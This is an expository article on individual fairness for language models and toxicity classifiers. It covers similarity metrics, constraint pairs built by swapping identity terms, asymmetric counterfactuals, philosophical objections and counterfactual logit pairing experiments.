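# Which inputs should be treated alike: similarity metrics and constraint sets in individual fairness for language models

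## Fairness as equal treatment of similar inputs

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outputs for inputs that are similar for the task. Computer scientists first stated it for decisions about people, such as which credit card a bank advertises to each website visitor, and others have since applied it to models that handle text. Much of that later work concerns content moderation. Websites that receive more comments than their staff can read often use a toxicity classifier, a model that gives each comment a score or label for whether it is abusive enough to remove.

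Suppose such a classifier receives the comment "My Muslim neighbours had a party until two in the morning", and then the same comment with "Christian" instead of "Muslim". A moderator would expect it to keep both or remove both, but it might treat them differently. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with five million queries and found that they frequently relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services also flagged too much harmless content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people.

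Two different verdicts do not by themselves make the classifier unfair, though. Someone must first specify which comments count as similar and how far the outputs for similar comments may differ. Similarity depends on the task, so the text alone does not settle this. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* (Dorner, Peychev et al., 2022) gives the example of two biographies, identical except for indicators of gender, that may well be similar for an employer but are not for a dating site.

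### The framework of Dwork and colleagues

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the idea its standard formal version. It starts from a set V of individuals (here, comments) and a set A of outcomes (here, "keep" and "remove"). The classifier M maps each comment x to a probability distribution Mx over the outcomes, then draws an outcome from that distribution. For example, it might remove a comment with probability 0.3. Randomising lets the probabilities change gradually from one comment to the next, whereas a classifier that can only output "keep" or "remove" has to switch abruptly between them at some point.

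A similarity metric d assigns a distance to every pair of comments, and the fairness condition is that for every x and y in V

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y),

where D measures how far apart two distributions are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. With two outcomes this is simply the gap between the two removal probabilities. If the Muslim and Christian versions of the party comment lie at distance 0.1, and the classifier removes one with probability 0.4, it must remove the other with a probability between 0.3 and 0.5.

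Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. In its general form, two outputs may differ by at most a fixed multiple L of the distance between their inputs. Dwork and colleagues set L to 1, which loses no generality because any other multiple can be included in the scale of d. The scale still matters because total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to be near 0 for similar comments and near 1 for very dissimilar ones. Dwork and colleagues consider this a weakness. Their alternative for D is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two probabilities of any outcome. If two comments have removal probabilities of 0.001 and 0.05, the total variation distance is only 0.049, although one comment is fifty times as likely to be removed as the other. The logarithmic measure is about 3.9.

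Many classifiers can satisfy the condition, including a constant mapping, which gives every comment the same distribution. The operator expresses its preferences through a loss function, which assigns a loss to each outcome for each comment. The task is then to find the distributions that minimise the expected loss while every pair respects its bound. The expected loss is linear in the outcome probabilities, which are the unknowns, and with two outcomes each bound amounts to two linear inequalities, p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) and p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y). The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves in time polynomial in the number of comments and outcomes. The program can still be large, since a thousand comments make 499,500 pairs. The solution covers only the comments in V. Dwork and colleagues note that extending the classifier from a sample to the full population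 is an additional challenge, and a moderation system depends on this extension because most of the comments it must classify are new.

The operator chooses the loss, but Dwork and colleagues wanted someone else to choose the metric d. They envisaged that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual refinement. They conceded that justifying the assumption that such a metric is available was one of the framework's most challenging aspects. *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that defining the metric would seem to require solving a non-trivial problem in fairness, and philosophers have raised their own objections. In *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) argue that even writing the metric down could be infeasible for a large population,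 and propose asking a panel of experts about a small sample of pairs instead.

### Chains of similar comments

Dwork and colleagues call d a metric, but they require only that it be non-negative and symmetric, and that every individual be at distance zero from itself. Some of their later theorems require more. The basic definition omits the triangle inequality, which says that the distance between two individuals is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. Omitting it is sensible if people are to supply the distances, since people who judge pairs one at a time have no particular reason to satisfy it.

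Take three comments. Comment a is "The Hindu family next door is loud", b is "The Hindus next door are loud", and c is "Hindus are loud". A panel might judge each step small, with d(a, b) = 0.1 and d(b, c) = 0.2, and yet see a complaint about one household and a slur on a whole religion as nearly unrelated, with d(a, c) = 0.9. These distances break the triangle inequality. The removal probabilities cannot break it, because they are ordinary numbers:

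|p(a) − p(c)| ≤ |p(a) − p(b)| + |p(b) − p(c)| ≤ 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

The panel's 0.9 has no effect, so entering it does not leave the classifier free to separate a from c, even if that was the intent.

In the linear program, suppose a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, the right verdicts are "keep" for a and "remove" for c, and either verdict has no loss for b. The expected loss is p(a) + 1 − p(c). Its minimum is 0.7, reached when the probabilities of removal for a, b and c are 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Without b, the minimum drops to 0.1. Including b therefore makes the classifier much worse on a and c, even though either verdict is acceptable for b itself. In general, the effective bound on the gap between two comments is the length of the shortest chain between them, and each comment added to V may create a shorter one. A small tolerance helps only a little. Kim and colleagues allow every gap to exceed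 its distance by up to a constant τ, and with τ = 0.05 the bound through b rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

### From a distance to a list of pairs

Most work on text uses a constraint set instead of graded distances. The set consists of constraint pairs, which are pairs of inputs that a fair model must treat the same way. Dorner and colleagues prove that this simplification loses nothing for a classifier with fixed, hard labels.

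Let the distance between two labels be 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. The Lipschitz condition then requires this distance to be at most L·d(x, x′). If L·d(x, x′) is at least 1, any two labels satisfy the condition. If it is less than 1, the label distance must be 0, so the labels must agree. Now let the similarity function φ(x, x′) be 0 ("treat alike") when d(x, x′) is below 1/L and 1 ("need not be treated alike") otherwise. A classifier meets the Lipschitz condition exactly when it gives the same label to both members of every pair with φ = 0.

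The list thus records only whether each pair's distance under d falls below 1/L, so the choice of cutoff matters a good deal. With L = 2, the list includes the pairs (a, b) and (b, c) above but not (a, c). With L = 5, it includes only (a, b). *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) argues that most research has worked on improving the distance and left this tolerance under-specified or dependent on the method. Zhao and Ng (2026) point out in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* that too wide a radius connects individuals who are not meaningfully similar, while too narrow a radius leaves many with nobody to compare them to.

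For scores, the list is cruder than the metric. If listed pairs must have equal scores, then a and b, which the metric allowed to differ by 0.1, cannot differ at all, while unlisted pairs can differ by any amount. If listed pairs need only fall on the same side of the removal threshold, a pair scoring 0.49 and 0.51 can violate the constraint while a pair scoring 0.51 and 0.99 passes. The list still provides some guarantee. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) calls a metric "trivial" if individuals are always either equal or maximally distant under it, but adds that such a metric may still carry significant information about which pairs are equivalent.

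Chains of similar inputs cause more trouble under equality constraints than under graded distances. In the three-comment example, each link widened the permitted gap, so a long enough chain would have permitted almost any gap between its ends. Under equality, if a and b must share a label, and b and c must too, then so must a and c, and so must the two ends of a chain of any length. With L = 2, the pair (a, c) is not in the constraint set, but the household complaint must still get the same label as the slur. If the constraint set is drawn as a graph, with comments as points and constraint pairs as lines between them, a classifier that satisfies every constraint gives all the comments in a connected cluster the same label.

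A single bad pair can therefore cause errors on many other inputs. Such pairs arise easily. Dorner and colleagues cite a harmless comment that dislikes a film for being "so old", which is no longer harmless when "gay" replaces "old". Researchers call the altered comment an asymmetric counterfactual because it looks like the original but deserves a different output. Suppose one cluster contains 400 harmless comments and another contains 300 toxic ones. If a single pair links the clusters, all 700 comments must receive the same label, and the best classifier that meets this constraint gets 300 of them wrong.

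One precaution is to ask people to group individuals instead of comparing pairs. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) describes judgments that sort individuals into classes of equally deserving people and link them only within each class, so the people sorting can see who is being linked to whom. Another precaution is to soften the requirement. Zhao and Ng, who warn that a few difficult comparisons may force substantial changes to a model, compare each prediction with a weighted average over its neighbours. However, deviations can cancel out in this average. A comment that scores 0.5 looks perfectly consistent if its two equally weighted neighbours score 0.1 and 0.9, though it matches neither.

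### Group fairness and causal counterfactuals

Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the error rate, to be equal across demographic groups. Because it constrains only averages, it can be satisfied even when individuals are treated unfairly. Suppose a classifier is given 100 comments about Muslims and 100 about Christians, with ten toxic comments in each set. If it removes the ten toxic comments about Christians and ten harmless ones about Muslims, the removal rates are equal. Dwork and colleagues similarly argued that a firm could satisfy statistical parity, which requires equal rates of each outcome across groups, by deliberately choosing the wrong members of a group.

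Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz condition guarantees near-equal rates for two groups only when the groups are close under d, meaning that moving one group's members a short distance on average could turn its distribution into the other's. In practice, training on pairs can narrow or widen gaps between groups. When Dorner and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on their full constraint set, the average gap between groups in the share of harmless comments correctly left up fell from 20.9 to 6.1 percentage points. But the gap in the share of toxic comments correctly caught rose from 5.8 to 15.7 points, which is a loss for anyone who wants every group protected equally from abuse.

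The word "counterfactual" has a causal meaning and a looser one. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a predictor counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person would have the same distribution had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed accordingly. Computing this requires a causal model of how the features arise. In the paper's car insurance example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more dangerously than anyone else. An insurer who charges by colour without looking at race is unfair on this definition, because a change of race would have changed the car's colour and therefore the price.

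Work on text mostly treats a counterfactual as a version of an input in which the group has changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the demand for equal outputs on such versions as a special case of the Lipschitz condition. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that counterfactual and individual fairness become indistinguishable once one ignores the connections between features. Ignoring those connections can hide unfairness. If race is linked to driving a red car, and the price depends on the car's color, changing only the race in the record leaves the price the same. Similarly, the edited text need not be what a member of the other group would have written.

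### Pair consistency and the constant classifier

Trained classifiers seldom satisfy every constraint, so researchers need to measure how fair they are. *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) presents several ways to compare classifiers that are not perfectly fair. A common measure for text is pair consistency, the share of pairs in a constraint set that get the same output, which Dorner and colleagues, among others, report as "individual fairness". This measure is lenient. If a comment has ten variants and the classifier's output changes for one, pair consistency is 90%, whereas a measure that requires agreement across all variants scores that comment zero.

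A more serious flaw is that a constant mapping scores 100% on any constraint set. A classifier that keeps every comment treats both members of every pair alike, and so does one that removes every comment. The Lipschitz condition limits how much outputs can differ but never requires them to differ. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025), which applies the condition to medical multiple-choice questions, also requires dissimilar pairs to receive different predictions, but that goes beyond the original framework.

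Researchers usually report accuracy alongside consistency, because a classifier that gives every input the same output is perfectly consistent. Plain accuracy is a poor check when toxic comments are rare, since a classifier that labels every comment non-toxic is nearly always right. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, so any constant two-class classifier scores 50%. Dorner and colleagues needed this check because they trained with counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), which penalizes the gap between a model's raw scores for the two members of a constraint pair. A constant model incurs no penalty. When they raised the penalty's weight from 5 to 125, consistency on human-checked pairs rose from 96.5% to 98.0%, but balanced accuracy fell from 85.9% to 81.8%.

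Another experiment added 10,000 plainly wrong pairs to the 100,000 generated pairs used for training. Each wrong pair matched a randomly chosen toxic comment with a randomly chosen harmless one. Balanced accuracy fell to 71.1% on average, with large differences between the five training runs. Pair consistency was 97.8%, no worse than without the wrong pairs and well above the 82.1% of a classifier trained with no pairs.

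## Deciding which differences may affect the output

A classifier trained on plainly wrong pairs can still score well on pair consistency, so someone has to decide beforehand which pairs belong in the constraint set. This person, the specifier, looks at how two texts differ and decides whether that difference should be allowed to change the output in the given application.

Whether a difference may affect the output depends on the use. Take the pair of biographies that differ only in indicators of gender. *Social Norm Bias* (2021) studies classifiers that sort online biographies into 28 occupations, and assumes that career prospects should not depend on gender. On that assumption, a recruiter's constraint set should include the pair. *SenSeI* (2020) applies the same judgment through a metric that ignores how changing the gender pronouns in a biography alters its embedding, the list of numbers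 a model uses to represent a text. A dating site could use neither this constraint nor this metric, because most of its users care about gender. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) criticises DiscrimEval, a benchmark that does not allow for this. DiscrimEval poses decisions such as whether to approve a loan or go on a date, and counts any gap between people who differ only in age, gender or race as discrimination. A model therefore passes only if the other person's gender and age do not affect its decision about the date.

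### Pairs that look alike but deserve different outputs

Even within one use, whether an edit should change the output can depend on the sentence. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found a toxicity classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" only 2%. Both sentences are innocuous, so the gap is a fault. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ by the same word, but a gap between them is arguably correct, because people on internet forums often use "gay" as an insult but not "straight". Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

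Suppose a classifier scores the two remarks 0.8 and 0.1 and removes anything above 0.5. If training makes it score both at 0.45, both remarks stay up. Gay readers then see an insult that the classifier used to remove, while straight readers are no worse off. If it scores both at 0.6 instead, it removes both, including a harmless remark that few people make. The constraint makes some error unavoidable, and in the first case the error falls on the more vulnerable group. Comments that invoke a stereotype about one group raise the same problem. Wang and colleagues give the example of "terrorist", which may do more harm when aimed at a Muslim person than at a girl.

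Garg and colleagues call a classifier f fair if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every x′ in Φ(x), the set of counterfactuals of x. Asymmetric counterfactuals can be excluded by leaving them out of Φ(x). They concede that a perfect Φ is hard to define, because the degree and direction of the asymmetry depend on the task and on the cultural sensitivities of the audience. They generally expect fewer asymmetric pairs when the original comment is non-toxic. A stereotype is usually about one group or a few, so most swaps make a stereotyping insult harmless, while a harmless comment usually stays harmless after a swap. The comment that a film was "so old" is an exception, because it becomes toxic only after the swap.

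Leaving a pair out of the constraint set allows different outputs but doesn't require them, so a classifier that keeps both "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" can still satisfy every remaining constraint. Someone who wants the insult removed has to specify which of the two sentences should score higher.

A single swap rule cannot serve every kind of identity. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, observes that research on fair machine learning has often measured racism in the same way as sexism, ableism and ageism, although other disciplines have described differences between them. "He is too old to drive at night" may be a remark about eyesight, but replacing "old" with "Jewish" makes the sentence almost certainly hostile.

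### Fleisher's objections

Deciding which differences may affect the output is partly a moral judgment, and Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that this makes individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness. He compares two universities that use software to select students who are likely to succeed. At one, the software has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and this preference predicts success accurately because racism on campus holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants typically have less access to preparation.

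For each university, we can write a metric under which the software satisfies the Lipschitz condition. The second university's metric would place a white applicant with a score of 1400 close to a Black applicant with a score of 1250. To say that this use of race is acceptable and the other is not, we have to judge what is fair before we have a metric. The definition is circular if fairness means treating similar people similarly and "similar" means similar in the respects that it is fair to consider.

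Fleisher concedes that the method may still be useful. Once people have made their judgments, a metric can aggregate them, and the Lipschitz condition can identify decisions that conflict with them. Dwork and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They expected the metric to be only society's best current approximation, so they wanted it to be public and open to revision, and they described their method as agnostic about whether the metric is correct. They also allowed for deliberately adjusted metrics, citing admissions offices that add points to the SAT scores of disadvantaged students.

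This reply does not remove the circularity, but it answers the practical worry, which matters more for a moderation system. If the operator publishes a list that treats "gay" and "straight" as interchangeable in every comment, outsiders can find the mistake and dispute it. Individual fairness is then a way to apply moral judgments consistently across many thousands of comments, but the judgments have to come from elsewhere.

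Fleisher's other objection is that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget (B), who has volunteered for charity, and Claire (C), who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and the same SAT score, 1300. Claire then retakes the test and gets 1320. The committee prefers Claire with the higher score (C+) to the original C, but may reasonably remain undecided between C+ and Bridget. Fleisher treats this indecision as a distance near zero, so d(B, C) ≈ 0 and d(B, C+) ≈ 0, but d(C, C+) must be noticeably larger, which violates the triangle inequality.

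The basic definition omits that inequality, but Fleisher's conference poster has a version of the argument that does not rely on it. Let A be Alice, an ideal student. If Bridget is as far from Alice as Claire is, and also as far as the improved Claire, who is nevertheless closer to Alice than the original Claire, then

d(A, B) = d(A, C) > d(A, C+) = d(A, B),

and d(A, B) would have to be greater than itself.

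Both versions make the questionable assumption that candidates whom the committee cannot rank are similar, or at least equally far from the ideal. A committee may be undecided precisely because the candidates are so different, and it could then set d(B, C) high without contradiction. But the fairness condition would then barely constrain how the two are treated, so it would not help with the hard choice. The same confusion can affect a list of text pairs. Suppose reviewers cannot say whether a crude joke about Muslims is worse than a polite proposal to exclude them from a club. If the specifier lists the two as a constraint pair, the classifier must give them the same verdict merely because the reviewers could not decide.

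### Gerrymandering through the features and the metric

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves that a specifier acting in bad faith can make the requirement almost empty by controlling the features and the metric. The specifier chooses features detailed enough that no two individuals share the same description, such as a complete DNA sequence, and uses the discrete metric, under which d(x, y) is 0 if the two descriptions are identical and 1 otherwise. Any two different individuals are then at distance 1. Total variation never exceeds 1, so D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) holds for any classifier M.

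This construction is easy for text because a comment's wording already distinguishes it from every other comment. Suppose a classifier removes the complaint about the noisy Muslim neighbours with probability 0.9 and never removes the Christian version. The gap of 0.9 is below the distance of 1, so the classifier passes. It would also pass if it removed every comment containing the word "Muslim". The similarity function φ equals 1 for every pair of different comments, and the constraint set is empty.

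Nobody who examined such a metric would accept it, but a partial version is harder to notice. An operator could add a single feature, such as whether a comment mentions a topic on a "security-related" list, and put Islam on the list. The Muslim and Christian versions of a comment would then be far apart, while all other distances stayed the same.

A sound metric does not prevent every manipulation either. In another of Räz's constructions, an individually fair predictor gives job applicants suitability scores between 0 and 1. The manipulator lowers every score between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.4, reduces every score above 0.5 by 0.1, and leaves the rest unchanged. No two scores move further apart, so the predictor remains individually fair.

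Suppose two groups of ten applicants each have four scores above 0.5. In the first group, five more applicants score 0.48 and one scores below 0.4. In the second, one scores 0.48 and five score below 0.4. A change to the scores then lowers the first group's average by 0.08 and the second's by 0.048. Nobody overtakes anybody else, so checking the ranking would not expose the change, but comparing group averages would. Räz adds that such a change need not be malicious, since it could come from normalising scores or sorting them into risk bins. The example is a good reason to report group statistics alongside pair consistency.

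### Editing a mention and editing a person

Making a counterfactual also assumes that one can change the group and hold everything else fixed. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that one cannot switch race on and off without affecting a person's other characteristics. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, goes further and rejects the model that defines discrimination as the "treatment effect of race" on otherwise identical people, neighbourhoods or schools. Kohler-Hausmann argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. On this view, recognising discrimination requires an account of the social meanings that constitute a racial category and a moral theory of what is fair in the given setting.

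Garg and colleagues reply that they change identity words in a text, not anyone's identity. This answers the worry about switching for comments about a group, because one can replace "Muslim" with "Christian" in the complaint about the party, keep every other word, and sensibly ask whether a moderator should give both versions the same verdict. The reply does not answer the point about social meaning. Asymmetric counterfactuals support that point, because nobody could tell from the edit alone that "gay" is an insult where "straight" is not.

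The reply is weaker when the edited words stand for the user's own identity. An auditor might change the first name in a request to a chatbot to find out whether it advises Black users differently. The edit is still exact, but the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about people. A name can also suggest age, class or region, and a user from the other group might have made a different request, worded differently. A common fix is to describe the result as the effect of perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in causal inference and question whether the effect amounts to discrimination. The auditor can safely report that this change of name altered this answer. To conclude that the chatbot discriminates against Black users, the auditor must also argue that the name conveyed race and that race should not have mattered to the request.

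### When a model should treat groups differently

Sometimes the user's group, or the group a question concerns, should affect the answer. Wang and colleagues call a model's ability to recognise such cases difference awareness. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 were based on the assumption that a fair model ignores group differences. Their own suite has eight benchmarks, four of which are descriptive and contain questions about facts or law, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four are normative and depend on a stated value, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype.

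Each benchmark contains 1,000 questions that call for distinguishing two groups and 1,000 that call for treating them alike. The model can choose either group or answer that they are equal. Let A be the number of difference questions on which it picks the correct group, and let D and E count the equal-treatment questions on which it wrongly picks one group or the other. Then

DiffAware = A / 1,000 and CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E).

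A model that always answers "equal" scores zero on DiffAware. CtxtAware falls when a model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Random guessing scores one third on both.

In tests in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o were nearly perfect on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware, and instructing models to avoid bias usually lowered their DiffAware scores.

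Newer models still have this problem. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the four normative benchmarks on ten models. GPT-5.6-Luna had a DiffAware score of 17.2% on harmful assumptions and 27.1% on harmful phrases, both below chance, but 76.8% on questions about affirmative action in particular occupations. When the researchers asked it to answer again, using three prompts, two of which warned against bias, its affirmative-action score fell to an average of 24.8%. They suggest that models follow the easier rule of equal treatment instead of answering the hard question of which differences are relevant.

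Zhang and colleagues tried asking the model whether group membership matters before asking for its answer. On affirmative action, this raised GPT-5.6-Luna's DiffAware to 89.7%, but the model now judged that membership mattered in 96.7% of the questions, when it actually mattered in half. Overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 51.9%, which implies that the model answered only about 14% of the equal-treatment questions correctly, down from 44%. When the researchers supplied the correct label, overall accuracy reached 85.9%. On harmful phrases, the benchmark closest to content moderation, correct labels hardly helped. DiffAware was 43.9% with correct labels and 42.7% with reversed ones, so the model had trouble judging which phrase was worse.

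An older model, Llama-3-8B, erred in the same direction when Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, asked it only whether a question calls for a distinction. For example, a Catholic diocese may prefer Catholics when it hires a director of religious education, but a manager choosing a software engineer has no such reason to consider ethnicity. The model answered "yes" to 88.6% of the prompts, when 50.2% warranted it. Fine-tuning on correct answers with explanations improved its decisions but made some of its explanations worse. In the diocese case, it justified the right answer by claiming that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues then repaired such explanations with further training. By the end, accuracy on equal-treatment prompts had risen from 11.3% to 72.6%.

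A specifier therefore cannot safely leave the decision to a model, and a correct label may rest on a bad reason. A difference in treatment also does not always show sensitivity to context. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) agrees that identical treatment of all groups is not the goal. Yet it found that models judged privileged speakers more harshly than marginalised ones for the same joke, and that the identities of speaker and listener affected judgments even of jokes about an unrelated group. Evaluations can check for both missing and unwarranted differences by including items that require different treatment and items that require equal treatment. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) includes 1,121 of the first kind and 698 of the second.

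### Questions to answer before building pairs

A specifier should answer these questions in writing before anyone generates a pair:

- What decision will the output inform, and whom does each kind of error hurt? An answer for hiring does not carry over to dating.
- Does the edit change whom the text is about, or who the user appears to be? If it changes the user's apparent identity, what else might the new name or phrase convey?
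- Which groups may replace one another, and in which contexts? Swaps between religions may need different rules from swaps between ages.
- Where a difference should affect the output, does the reason lie in fact, law or a value? Legal answers need a country and a date. The legal questions of Wang and colleagues, for instance, reflect United States law at the end of 2024.
- For an asymmetric pair, which text should receive the higher score, and why?
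- Which features may make two texts dissimilar, and who may add to them?
- What happens to a pair that reviewers cannot agree on? Leaving it out is safer than treating their indecision as similarity.
- Who can see the list and challenge an entry, and when will the operator revise it?

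## Building pairs by swapping identity words

The simplest way to make a constraint pair is word replacement, which takes an existing comment and swaps a word that names one group for a word that names another. This requires a list of such words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, compiled the list that much of the later work on toxicity uses. They wanted to know why a classifier trained on Wikipedia discussion pages gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of comments overall, so the classifier had learned to associate the word itself with toxicity. They compiled 51 common identity terms by hand and looked for similar imbalances.

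Their remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. Garg and colleagues instead built pairs using 50 identity terms from this work, then trained classifiers to score the two members of each pair alike.

### From a word list to a gap

Let A be the list. For two terms a and a′ in A, the function Φ_{a,a′} takes a comment x and replaces every a with a′ and every a′ with a. If x contains neither term, the function returns nothing. Φ_A(x) collects the results for all pairs in A. With 50 terms, a comment that contains exactly one of them has 49 counterfactuals. A comment that contains two, such as "My Christian and Muslim neighbours both fast", has 97. Of these, 48 replace only the first term, 48 replace only the second, and one swaps the two.

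The counterfactual token fairness gap (CTF gap) of a comment is the average difference between its score and the scores of its counterfactuals:

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all x′ in Φ_A(x).

The classifier that scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02 scored the same sentence at 0.28 with "Jewish", 0.46 with "Muslim" and 0.04 with "Christian". If these five words were the whole list, "Some people are gay" would have a gap of (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. A dataset's gap is the average gap of all comments that have at least one counterfactual.

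Garg and colleagues' definition of fairness limits the score difference for every counterfactual, so averaging the differences makes their measure more lenient than the definition. If a comment has 49 counterfactuals and the classifier gives 48 of them the same score as the original but is off by 0.96 on the last, the gap is only 0.02. They measured the gap only on comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because swaps in short comments more often make sense. The results below are therefore weak evidence about long comments.

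### Blindness, augmentation and logit pairing

Garg and colleagues compared three ways to shrink the gap. Blindness replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier's input shows that a comment mentions some identity but not which one, and the gap on listed terms is always zero. With blindness, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so both were wrongly flagged at their threshold of 0.5. The original classifier had wrongly flagged only one of them. The placeholder on its own scored 0.54, presumably because it stands in for all the listed terms, including those that appear mostly in abuse.

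Blindness also hides only the words on its list. "Christian" was not among the terms used in training, so the classifier still received the word and scored "Some people are Christian" at 0.16, while the Jewish and Muslim versions scored 0.61. Other words in the sentence, such as "church" or "temple", may also reveal the group.

Counterfactual augmentation keeps the identity words in the text and adds swapped copies of the training comments, each with the label of its original, to teach the classifier to ignore the swapped word. The effect was weak, with scores of 0.82 for "gay" and 0.11 for "straight". The training objective doesn't compare the two comments in a pair, so the classifier can get both labels roughly right while scoring the comments far apart.

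Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) adds that comparison. The classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, g(x), and then converts it into a probability f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x))). If y is the correct label and J the ordinary loss for wrong predictions, training minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|,

where both sums run over the training comments and E is the average over counterfactuals x′ drawn at random from Φ(x). To save computation, Garg and colleagues drew one counterfactual per comment, replacing each identity term in it with a random other one. The weight λ sets how much a difference within a pair costs relative to a wrong prediction.

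Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the gay/straight pair would add about 7.8λ to the loss. Comparing logits also penalises differences that are very small in the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 differ by only 0.018, but their logits differ by 2.3.

With λ = 5, the classifier scored both sentences 0.14, treating them equally and classifying both correctly. Garg and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the identity terms (1 for vectors that point the same way) was 0.87, compared with 0.25 in the original classifier. CLP had nearly merged the listed terms into one, much as blindness does, but a single identity term on its own scored low, at 0.12 on average.

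### Terms on the list and terms left off it

The classifiers were convolutional networks, neural networks that detect short word patterns. Garg and colleagues trained them on 160,000 Wikipedia comments and averaged each result over ten training runs. They measured fairness on comments from a different internet forum, where identity terms were more common. Of the 50 terms, 35 were available during training. They held out the other 15, which were 12 single words and three two-word terms, to test whether the classifiers would also become fair towards groups not listed during training.

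| Training method | Non-toxic comments, training terms | Non-toxic comments, held-out terms | Toxic comments, training terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.241 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.000 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.155 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.010 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| CLP on non-toxic comments only, λ = 1 | 0.012 | 0.095 | 0.029 |

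The table gives CTF gaps, so smaller is better. CLP with λ = 5 removed about 99% of the gap on the training terms but 16% on the held-out terms. Garg and colleagues describe CLP as generalising better than blindness, which is true but generous. As λ rose a hundredfold, the held-out gap went from 0.078 to 0.084 and back to 0.076, so a stronger penalty did not reliably help unlisted groups. The variant trained on non-toxic comments did slightly worse on these terms than ordinary training. These results would be expected if CLP works mainly by making the embeddings of listed terms more similar, because nothing does the same for unlisted terms.

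Dorner and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with RoBERTa, a larger pretrained language model. An untreated classifier had a pair consistency of 78.4% on swaps between the 50 terms and 81.3% on swaps from a much longer list. Masking the 50 terms raised these figures to 99.8% and 88.4%, and CLP raised them to 98.3% and 89.1%. More of the gain carried over to the longer list than in the earlier experiment, but the two lists share words such as "gay", so not all the terms in the longer list were new. The 0.7-point difference between masking and CLP on that list is smaller than the uncertainty over five training runs.

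### The cost on toxic comments

On comments that contain an identity term, the methods that shrank the gap recognised harmless comments better and toxic ones worse. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for every method. Garg and colleagues measured it on a test set covering all kinds of comments, using the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random non-toxic one, which stayed between 0.962 and 0.964.

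This was partly due to asymmetric counterfactuals. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid them by applying the CLP penalty only to non-toxic comments, where they should be rarer. The last row of the table shows that this did not work. The gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, although no toxic comment had been part of any pair. This happened because the classifier uses the same embeddings for all comments. If it learns to represent "gay" and "straight" almost identically in harmless comments, that also affects how it processes insults. It may then be unable to separate an asymmetric pair even if the constraint set omits that pair.

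Garg and colleagues compared the CLP classifier (λ = 5) with the original on toxic comments that contained identity terms. CLP missed 83 comments that the original had caught, and caught 20 that the original had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 and none of the 20 had an asymmetric counterfactual.

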